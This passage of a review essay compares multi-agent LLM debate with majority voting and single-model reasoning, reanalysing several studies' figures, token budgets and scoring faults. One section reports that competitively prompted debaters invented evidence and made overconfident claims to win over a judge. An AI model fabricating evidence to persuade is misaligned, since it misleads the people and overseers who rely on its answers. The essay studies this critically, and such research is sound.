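Choi and colleagues also tested the effect of a single round more directly. They stopped sparse debates on formal logic at a given round, ran the next round five times from there, and compared average accuracy before and after. Across three rounds and two models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3 points.

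### One exposed agent in the same model

The model in *Debate or Vote* extends easily to a group in which one agent has read a false passage, though the paper does not cover misinformation. Choi and colleagues show that when agents start with different beliefs, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if all the agents read one another and their tallies have the same total, but individual beliefs can drift.

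In this invented example, four agents start with a belief of 0.8 in the correct answer and the exposed agent starts with 0.2. There are two possible answers, and every agent reads all five replies. Each starting belief has a weight of five counts, and each reply adds one. The average belief is (4 × 0.8 + 0.2)/5 = 0.68, so the expected number of correct replies is 3.4. After one round, the expected belief is (4 + 3.4)/10 = 0.74 for an unexposed agent and (1 + 3.4)/10 = 0.44 for the exposed agent, which leaves the average at 0.68.

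| | Five unexposed agents | Four unexposed, one exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief before and after one round | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Correct majority before | 94% | 85% |
| Correct majority after | 92% | 80% |

The vote before the exchange is the exposure-matched baseline. Against it, the interaction effect is about −5 points with the exposed agent and −2 without it. About three of the five points are lost because the unexposed agents move toward the exposed one. After that shift, four agents with beliefs of 0.74 and one with a belief of 0.44 would reach a correct majority 82% of the time if they voted independently. The other two points are lost because the agents now share errors.

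After the same exchange, the exposed agent's chance of answering correctly rises from 20% to 44%, while the group's answer becomes less reliable. An experimenter who tracked only that agent would report that its peers had corrected it.

Whether the exchange helps or hurts the vote depends on which side has the majority. If all five agents had a belief of 0.2, the vote would be right 6% of the time before the exchange and 8% after it, because shared luck also makes a bad majority more likely to fail. The effect is smaller when the agents' beliefs have more weight, since five more counts would barely change an opinion based on 50. The illustration therefore gives a reason to expect some harm from one exposed agent, but only an experiment can measure how much.

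### Whether agents do more than count

The model's strongest assumption is that an agent adds one count for each answer, whatever argument comes with it, so a correct derivation has the same weight as a confident mistake. If agents can tell good reasoning from bad even slightly, correction outweighs corruption and belief drifts toward the truth.

Choi and colleagues tested how much such a drift could help by building it into the debate. In their oracle variant, an agent that has once given the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five decentralized rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above the vote. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the right answers in advance. Even with them, it scored 94% on arithmetic, compared with 99% for the plain vote, because the mistaken agents can still converge on one wrong answer. Two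 correct agents win the vote if the other three give different wrong answers, but lose if those three settle on the same number.

Two other variants use the majority's answer instead of the correct one. A "conformist" agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. A "follower" adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time and otherwise generates a new answer. After two decentralized rounds, both scored about 76%, compared with 73% for ordinary debate. Neither beat a vote on the opening answers, which scored 76.9%. The variants improved debate by making it preserve the result of that vote, which requires only a third as many answers as two rounds of debate.

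Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the counting assumption in *When Debate Helps*. They chose questions on which a group's opening answers included both a correct and an incorrect one, then varied what the target agent's peers said while keeping the question and the agent's first reply fixed. In one test, they took a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning, removed every stated answer from both, and matched them in length. Agents favored the right answer much more after reading the correct reasoning, whereas an agent that only counts answers should react to both in the same way. In the typical case, the odds of the right answer were at least seven times as high after correct reasoning as after incorrect reasoning. This held for both models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on both sets of questions.

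In a companion test, agents were right 66% of the time after reading three short messages supporting the correct answer, up from 33% with neutral messages. This result is less informative than it looks, because an agent that only counted endorsements would also move toward an answer backed by three peers, and would move just as far if that answer were wrong.

Whether this sensitivity is strong enough for debate to beat a vote depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues found no gain over voting for the older Qwen2.5-3B, which behaved much as the counting theory predicts, and a lasting gain for Qwen3-4B. Their main comparison was between a three-round debate among four agents, which produced 16 answers, and a vote over 20 samples. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6%. With OLMo, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. Debate's lead with Qwen3-4B shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8 without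 the 60 questions on morality, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. In five later runs, the same kind of debate averaged 68% on those questions, so the single score of 50% is hard to rely on.

Their method of counting gains and losses separately is useful for any such comparison. Debate improves on the opening vote when it corrects more wrong results than it introduces. It can correct a result when the group adopts a right answer that only a minority gave at first, or finds one that nobody gave. It introduces an error when it persuades a correct majority to change its answer. On 3 to 6% of the competition problems in MATH500, the opening vote was wrong although at least one OLMo agent had the correct answer, yet all four groups tested scored lower after debate than on their opening vote.

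Other researchers have changed the update rule so that it is no longer neutral. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to state a confidence from 0 to 10 and to take their peers' confidence into account. Correct answers then add more to the tallies if they tend to come with higher confidence. In the earlier example, an agent that starts at 0.8 and reads three correct and two wrong answers drops to 0.7. If each correct answer counted double, it would end at 10/13, or 0.77. Zhu and colleagues also start the debate from a more varied set of answers, which is more likely to include the correct one. They report higher accuracy than both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for an agent's private critique of what it has read, and argues that training can align that critique with the truth.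 *Breaking the Martingale Curse* attributes the problem to correlated errors and has agents predict their peers' answers.

A different assumption can change the theorem's conclusion. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, model agents as inferring a hidden concept behind the question. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the two theories, noting that debate can outperform a majority vote under Hu and colleagues' conditions but is neutral on average under Choi and colleagues' symmetry condition. The theorems are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether an agent gets information from its peers' reasoning beyond their answers. That has to be measured for each model and task.

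### The case against common debate designs

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (published at ICML in 2026) that debate has performed poorly because of what its usual instructions reward. They divide existing designs into two families. In competitive debate, two agents defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In consensus-seeking debate, where they place Du and colleagues' procedure, agents revise their answers until they agree.

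Competitive debaters gain from persuading the judge whether or not they are right, and Chen and colleagues found invented evidence and overconfident claims in the transcripts. Their analysis borrows from the economics of cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. When the speakers' only aim is to win, one stable outcome is that the judge learns nothing about the truth from their messages. An ideal judge would then ignore the messages and do as well as with no debate, but a real judge may be misled and do worse. Consensus-seekers gain from agreeing, so they tend to drop disagreements that could have exposed a mistake. A strong agent may give up a correct answer to match a weaker one.

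Their alternative is collaborative debate. Two agents first answer alone, and if they agree, the process stops. If they disagree, each presents its own side but is told to help find the truth by supplying points the other has missed, accepting the other's valid points, naming a weakness in its own argument and stating its confidence. A program checks that quotations appear word for word in the source. A judge, running on the same model as the first debater, then reads the exchange and decides.

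Chen and colleagues prove that this design is at least as good as the other two, but the proof depends heavily on their definitions. They define a collaborative debater as one whose goal is to give the judge information about the right answer. They also evaluate competitive debate at its worst stable outcome and the other designs at their best. Prompting a model to be honest does not guarantee that it has the goal in the definition, so support for the design has to come from the experiments.

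The main task is error detection. Agents read a response written by GPT-4 and decide whether it contains a mistake. There are 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing math problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and judging whether a question can be answered. The score is F2, which combines precision (how many flagged responses are really faulty) with recall (how many faulty responses get flagged) and gives recall more weight. These are averages over ten runs, with the judge's model listed first:

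| Pair | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The collaborative design scored highest of the debate designs for every pair and beat the better single model for three of the four pairs. It led the consensus-seeking design by about one to three points. The competitive design did far worse, partly because it holds a debate on every response, so when both agents agree, one must argue for an answer it did not give. Skipping the debates where the agents already agreed improved its results, but it still scored below the collaborative design.

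Chen and colleagues also ran a baseline that earlier tests of mixed teams had lacked, a vote over repeated samples from both models. Its F2 leveled off at about 82 by 28 model calls, below the score for collaborative debate. The debate, at about 14,700 tokens per response, also beat self-consistency over 14 samples from either model. This is good evidence that debate's gain over voting did not come from a larger budget.

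The scoring weakens it, because a procedure can raise its F2 just by flagging more responses, without getting better at telling good responses from bad. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contain an error, so a program that flagged every response would have perfect recall and 62% precision, for an F2 of about 89. No debate about these responses averages more than 86.3. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and flagging everything would score about 76.8. In the single-run results, the collaborative design exceeds that for only one of six pairs, Llama3.1-70B with DeepSeek-R1, at 78.0.

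On mathematics, the debate design roughly matched voting. With 16 model calls, a debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B scored 90.6% on GSM8K, compared with 90.8% for Qwen alone with self-consistency. On the harder AIME competition, the debate scored 20% and Qwen alone scored 13%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The clearest advantage was on harmful requests. With eight calls, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Qwen alone and 0.3% of the time against the collaborative pair.

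The error-detection gains also depended on combining different models. When both debaters and the judge were GPT-4o-mini, the collaborative design averaged 80.9, below the 82.2 of one GPT-4o-mini answering alone. Choi and colleagues' main experiments used identical agents, so the two papers' results agree for groups of that kind.

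## Three agents debating for three rounds against nine independent samples

Choi and colleagues compared their debates with votes that used at most a third as many answers. Ferreira and colleagues gave both methods the same number of answers and compared them on 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models come from eleven vendors and have between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. Most are small, because debate can do little to improve a model that already answers nearly every question correctly.

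The main experiment compares three copies of a model, which each answer once and revise twice, with a majority vote over nine samples from the same model. The study also compares teams of five and seven agents with proportionally larger votes. Every method is tested on the same 100 questions in each of four tasks, and on the same 40 computer scientists in a biography task. The study includes more than 5,500 runs across all variants.

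| Average over 23 models (%) | Single agent | Nine samples | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Debate beat the single agent by three to seven points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Voting did about as well as debate on the first two and 2.3 points better on CommonsenseQA, the only one of the four question tasks where the gap between debate and voting is hard to explain by chance.

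The single-agent column may understate what one plain answer would score, because the single agent was also asked to double-check its answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU in this condition, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The averages also hide large differences between models. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 55% with debate and 40% with the vote, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 78% with debate and 85% with the vote.

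The last column comes from a test of whether debate works better when agents reason differently. Ferreira and colleagues gave each agent an eccentric persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans or a pirate captain, and accuracy fell on every task. Role-playing itself seems to hurt small models. Variety did not cause the drop, because three nearly identical personas did more harm than three very different ones. The nearly identical personas lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 7.3 points compared with a debate without personas.

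### Scoring biographies without a vote

A biography has no single final answer, so neither method could end in a vote on this task. A program split each biography into claims at its bullet points. Three judge models (Google's Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B) compared each claim with a reference article and labeled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is the share of supported claims among those labeled supported or contradicted. The two OpenAI judges gave very similar verdicts, so the researchers averaged their scores first and then averaged the result with Gemma's.

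For each subject, Ferreira and colleagues separately pooled the claims from the debate's three final biographies and from the nine independent drafts. Pooling keeps one unusual draft from deciding the score, but it does not filter out errors as a vote does. Nine drafts of equal length that are each 55% accurate are still 55% accurate together. Eight of the models happened to write an unrepresentative biography in the single-agent condition, so the independent drafts' nine-point lead over debate is partly a product of the scoring. Ferreira and colleagues also read the lead as a sign that seeing other agents' biographies makes an agent less accurate. This is plausible, but the comparison is unequal because it pools three biographies for debate and nine for independent sampling.

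### Answers, tokens and running time

Debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the nine-sample vote, but it used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents reread the conversation. Debate also took 1.6 times as long, about 20 minutes per batch of questions compared with 12. The nine samples can run in parallel, while each debate round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many samples would cost as many total tokens as a debate. Let *K* be the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds including the opening answers, and *r* the answer's share of the tokens in one sample (prompt plus answer). If each agent reads only its peers' latest replies, the equivalent number of samples is

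*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

With three agents and three rounds, this is 9 + 12*r*. The 12 is the number of replies agents read, since each of the three agents reads two peers in each of the two later rounds. The total is then equivalent to 9 to 21 samples. If agents reread every message from all earlier rounds, the formula becomes *KT* + ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*, or 9 + 27*r*, and the upper limit rises to 36. A ratio of 3.4 puts Ferreira and colleagues' debates at about 31 samples, so their nine-sample vote tied with debate using less than a third of the total tokens.

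*PACE* lists six resources that a comparison can match: thinking tokens (the unit Tran and Kiela hold constant), total tokens, money, delay, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools such as a compiler. No experiment can equalize all six, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is to ask which side a mismatch favors. A comparison can credit debate with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource. It rules out a gain if the baseline used no more of that resource and scored at least as well.

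In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single greedy answer. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared against a baseline with several samples. Six of the nine studies were skeptical to begin with, so this share is weak evidence about the literature as a whole. In a new test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debate's 15 answers used about as many tokens as 22 samples.

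### Empty replies counted as wrong answers

Rereading can also make a debate fail. A model has a context window, which limits the combined length of its prompt and reply. Some models in Ferreira and colleagues' pool write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. When several of them debate, the conversation can fill the window and leave no room for a reply. The software then returns an empty answer, which the scoring program marks wrong. The vote avoids this problem because its prompts don't get longer.

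The fault affected five models first run with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. In seven-agent debates on GSM8K, MMLU and biographies, 93 to 100% of Qwen3.5-27B's final replies were empty. Over 276 comparisons, covering 23 models, four tasks and three team sizes, debate at first trailed the vote by 1.84 points. Leaving out the affected runs reduced the gap to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced it to 0.06, so this technical fault accounted for almost all of debate's apparent shortfall.

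A second fault favored debate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate scored 3.2 points higher than the vote, although chance could explain the gap. Eight reasoning models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, and many independent samples ran out of tokens in the middle of a derivation. Debaters could start from a peer's answer and finish sooner. With a limit of 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

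The same limit may also have lowered the vote's scores on GSM8K, where the three Qwen3.5 models scored 90 to 94% with nine samples, below both their single-agent scores (93 to 96%) and their debate scores (97 to 98%). In the corrected GPQA runs, on the other hand, debate tied with the vote while typically generating only 0.6 times as many tokens, even though both methods produced the same number of answers.

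### Mixed teams and votes over the same roster

The vote must use the same models in the same proportions as the debate to isolate the effect of discussion in a mixed team. To match a debate in which three different models gave nine answers in total, Ferreira and colleagues took three independent samples from each model and counted the votes.

| Team | Number of teams | Debate (%) | Same-roster vote (%) | Difference (points) |
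|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 |

The loss among three-model teams is small, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.61 points, and a second set of questions gave a loss of 0.93. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 pairings of team and task, and the median difference was zero. Teams of three strong models gained 0.44 points from debating, while most weaker combinations lost. Splitting the table's five kinds of team by task gives 20 comparisons. Debate clearly won only one, by 2.8 points on MMLU with the weakest of four models doubled, and one such result in 20 could easily be luck.

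Mixing models helped some weak teams a great deal. In 19 pairings of team and task, a debating team beat its own best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by 13.5 points on average and the same-roster vote by 16.4, so the benefit came from pooling different models and did not require debate.

Ferreira and colleagues report a finding that seems to contradict this. When the majority of the opening answers was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. But these figures cover only questions that the opening vote got wrong, so they leave out cases where debate overturned a right majority. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, the opening vote was right 84.6% of the time, and the vote after two exchanges was right 87.4% of the time. If those teams also corrected 63.7% of their wrong majorities,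 the corrections would have added almost ten percentage points. They gained less than three, so they would have lost about seven points by abandoning right answers.

The vote that beats mixed teams uses nine answers, while the opening vote in a debate uses three. The six extra samples also correct some wrong majorities. Mistakes in a mixed team are probably easier to correct by either method, since the third model may have knowledge that the other two lack, whereas three copies of one model tend to lack the same knowledge. Debate can therefore correct most of its wrong opening majorities and still score a point lower than the nine-answer vote.

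### Teams of unequal ability

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied how a weak member affects a debate. They built ten three-agent teams from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU when working alone. The agents answered, debated for two rounds and voted. For seven of the teams, the table compares the final vote with a vote on the opening answers, averaged over five sets of 100 questions per task.

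| Vote before → after debate (%) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
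| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Across all ten teams, debate lowered 21 of 30 scores, including every score on CommonsenseQA, though many of the drops are no larger than the standard errors of one to four points. The last two rows show the effect of a weak member most clearly. Three Llama agents lost about four points by debating, and replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss on every task. A weak agent shows its peers bad reasoning much as an exposed agent would, though nobody planted its errors and they vary from question to question.

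The vote here counts three answers while the debate produces nine, so debate's losses are conservative, but gains like those of the one-of-each team might disappear against a nine-sample vote. The handling of ties also affects the comparison. Mistral alone got 34.2% on GSM8K, so at least one of two Mistral agents could have been right on at most about 68% of questions. The opening vote of one GPT and two Mistral agents still scored 90.2%, which is possible only if the program settled most three-way ties in GPT's favor, making that team's vote nearly equivalent to asking GPT alone.

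Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, especially when no peer agreed with them. Prompts that promised a payoff for correct answers did not help. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents made helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%, where a case is one agent on one question. Their study included newer models, many of which reason at length, which may explain the difference.

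Discussion has also outperformed a majority vote among models of unequal ability. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and let them talk for four rounds. The teams outscored a majority vote on all five, including by 28% to 14% on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam and by 51% to 44% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. A majority vote counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's, and discussion seems to have corrected for that. But the best member alone matched or beat the team on every benchmark. Several samples from that member would have been a harder baseline to beat, and might have used less compute.

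### Which questions benefit from debate

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could gain by choosing when to use it. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this idea with two models of about 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They compared one greedy answer, a vote over three samples, and a debate in which two agents criticize each other and a moderator decides.

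| Accuracy (%) | Greedy | Vote | Debate | Best method chosen per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

On average, debate beat voting only on MuSiQue, and by less than a point, although the paper describes it as slightly better. All three methods were limited to 960 generated tokens per question, but their actual use differed. On MuSiQue, Llama typically generated 26 tokens when voting and 518 when debating. On GSM8K, the limit may instead have hurt debate, since it left only 64 to 192 tokens per turn for working out a problem.

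With Llama, debate's 3.4-point lead on MuSiQue is the net result of many gains and losses. Of 300 questions, debate got 47 right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right. With Ministral, the counts were 27 and 33. Choosing perfectly when to debate would therefore score far higher than always or never debating, as the last column of the table shows.

Hu and colleagues tried to predict the useful cases from how far the three samples agreed. These are Llama's results on MuSiQue:

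| Three samples | Questions | Debate corrected | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate is fairly safe when all three samples differ, partly because the vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions, which left few correct answers to overturn. Disagreement is a poor guide to where debate is needed, because 31 of the 47 corrections came on questions where at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer. In 17 of those 31, all three had agreed. To find unanimous wrong answers, the researchers showed Llama its own unanimous answers, asked for one reason each might be wrong, and let it change or keep the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right, so its responses did not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

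Debating only when all three samples differed raised accuracy over the better of always voting and always debating, by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The experiment did not test the obvious alternative of drawing a few more samples to break the three-way tie.

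## Equal thinking budgets on clean and corrupted text

A single model can also use its budget for one long line of reasoning instead of several short answers. In April 2026, Tran and Kiela compared one model under a cap on thinking tokens with five multi-agent designs that split the same cap among their agents.

The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each question requires a chain of facts, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The MuSiQue questions were limited to the 1,175 that take four steps. The prompts contained no source passages, so the models had to recall the facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each graded its own answers against a reference answer.

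In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, one agent works on each step and passes its result on, and a final agent writes the answer. In the subtask design, agents work on separate parts of the question at the same time. The roles design uses two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the debate, two agents answer, each criticizes the other's answer and proposes a better one, and a judge picks between them. In the ensemble, several agents answer without seeing one another's work, and a judge picks the best answer.

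| Cap on thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

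These are average accuracies (%) over the four models and two question sets. The single model has the highest average at every cap except 100 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason. Its lead over debate shrinks from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000.

The baseline here is one long answer rather than a vote, so subtracting its score from debate's does not give the interaction effect. The ensemble is a closer comparison because its agents never communicate, but it uses a judge instead of a vote count to choose the answer. At 10,000 tokens, the ensemble tied with debate, which suggests that the critiques added little at that budget beyond having several answers to choose from.

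### Equal caps and unequal use

A token cap sets only an upper limit, so a single model and a debate can use different amounts under the same cap. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, Qwen used an average of 1,462 alone and 4,465 in a debate, and scored 27.1% alone and 24.4% in the debate. DeepSeek used 724 tokens alone and 2,506 in a debate, and scored 41.7% and 36.0%, respectively. Debate scored lower for both models even though it used more than three times as many tokens.

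The Gemini models behaved differently. At 10,000 tokens, debate beat the single model on both question sets with both Gemini models, and lost all four comparisons with Qwen and DeepSeek. Its most consistent lead was with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue:

| Cap | Single (%) | Debate (%) | Tokens reported, single | Tokens reported, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.8 | 41.2 | 84 | 310 |
| 500 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 442 | 310 |
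| 1,000 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 816 | 661 |
| 2,000 | 41.2 | 44.8 | – | 1,777 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 47.0 | 1,526 | 4,644 |
| 10,000 | 42.8 | 45.8 | 1,522 | 6,615 |

(The paper's single-model token count at 2,000 is identical to the one it gives for Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably through a copying error, so the table omits it.)

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the thinking text that Gemini displays is a summary, while the budget and the reported token count refer to the full thinking. Tran and Kiela noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a cap of 10,000, reported 1,687 thinking tokens but displayed only about 359. They concluded that the reported count was inflated, but summarization is a simpler explanation. The reported count is therefore the better guide to how much a model thought, and the length of the displayed text is a poor one.

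Google also warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot its budget, and lists 128 tokens as the smallest budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A debate has four thinking calls, two for answers and two for critiques. An even split gives each call 25 tokens under a cap of 100 and 125 under a cap of 500, both below the minimum. This would explain why debate used the same 310 tokens under both caps. Under the 100-token cap, debate did nearly four times as much thinking as the single model, so its ten-point lead there does not come from a matched comparison. Debate leads the overall average at that cap by eight points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone accounts for nearly five of them.

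The results at 500 and 1,000 tokens are better evidence for debate, which scored three to four points higher with fewer reported thinking tokens. Having several answers to choose from does not explain this lead, since the ensemble scored only 32.5% at 1,000 tokens. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so neither gap is decisive alone, but debate led at all six caps. (The paper's 95% intervals are too narrow for 1,175 questions, and a few exclude the score they describe.) The comparison may still favor debate, because the cap covers only thinking and a critic could do extra reasoning in its reply without using the budget.

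At the two largest caps, debate used three to four times as many tokens as the single model. Tran and Kiela also tried a prompt that told the single model to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9% at 2,000 tokens and 45.5% at 5,000, close to debate's 44.8% and 47.0%. Part of debate's advantage at those caps therefore came from getting the model to think longer.

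### Why a message cannot contain more than its source

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single model to do at least as well as a group. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single model can read, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C*. Since the agents have no other source, anything *M* reveals about *Y* must already be in *C*. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, expresses this as

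*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I*(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *C*, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely cities, two in France and two in Spain. A context that identifies the city provides two bits, enough to settle two yes-or-no questions. A message that names only the country provides one bit, so its reader must still guess between two cities.

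Someone who has *C* could write the message *M* and then apply any rule a reader would use to get an answer from it. The lowest error rate achievable from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns an ideal reader that extracts everything its text implies. Such a reader would gain nothing from thinking at length about a question, because reasoning derived from the question adds no information about the answer. Real models gain a great deal, as when the single model's average rose from 29.0% to 41.8% after the cap went from 100 to 1,000 tokens. An ideal reader would also never lose accuracy by reading an extra passage, since it could ignore the passage, but the single agents that Becker and colleagues tested did lose accuracy.

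The argument also does not quite fit the systems in the experiment. The agent that gives the final answer reads both the question and the messages, which together contain at least as much information as the question alone. If that agent does worse than a single model, the cause must be how it uses the text. In the sequential design, for example, it is told not to solve the question itself.

The comparison also assumes that one model can read everything. When two agents have different documents, each can learn something new from the other's messages. A single model given both documents would again have at least as much information, but if one document is false, that model would read it too. The theorem therefore cannot show whether a group gains protection by keeping the false document away from some of its members.

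The answers give a partial check on how much information is lost in the agents' messages. Qwen at 1,000 tokens answered 96 MuSiQue questions correctly alone but incorrectly in the sequential design, and another 60 correctly only in the sequential design. In about 27 of the 96 failures, the correct answer appeared in the sequential agents' thinking but not in the final answer. In the other 69 or so, no agent wrote down the correct answer, though the agents may still have lost useful intermediate facts between steps.

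### Damage to a model's own reasoning

The theory allows groups to outperform a single model when that model uses its context poorly. Tran and Kiela tested this by having Qwen write up to 1,000 tokens of thinking on each MuSiQue question. A program then corrupted the thinking but left the question intact, and the model wrote its answer from both. Deletion removed random words, masking replaced random words with a placeholder, substitution replaced tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary, and a fourth method inserted irrelevant sentences. Tran and Kiela compared the single model with the sequential design and did not test debate.

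| Corruption | Amount | Single (%) | Sequential (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Deletion | 30% | 24.5 | 22.1 |
| Deletion | 50% | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| Deletion | 70% | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| Masking | 30% | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| Masking | 50% | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Masking | 70% | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Substitution | 30% | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| Substitution | 50% | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| Substitution | 70% | 20.0 | 22.5 |
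| Distractors | 10 sentences | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| Distractors | 20 sentences | 25.4 | 23.2 |
| Distractors | 30 sentences | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The sequential design overtook the single model by 1.1 points when the program masked 70% of the text and by 2.5 points when it substituted 70%. On uncorrupted text the two systems disagreed on 156 questions, which gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about one point. Chance could therefore explain the lead under masking, but it is a less likely explanation for the lead under substitution. The single model stayed ahead at 70% deletion and with any number of distractors.

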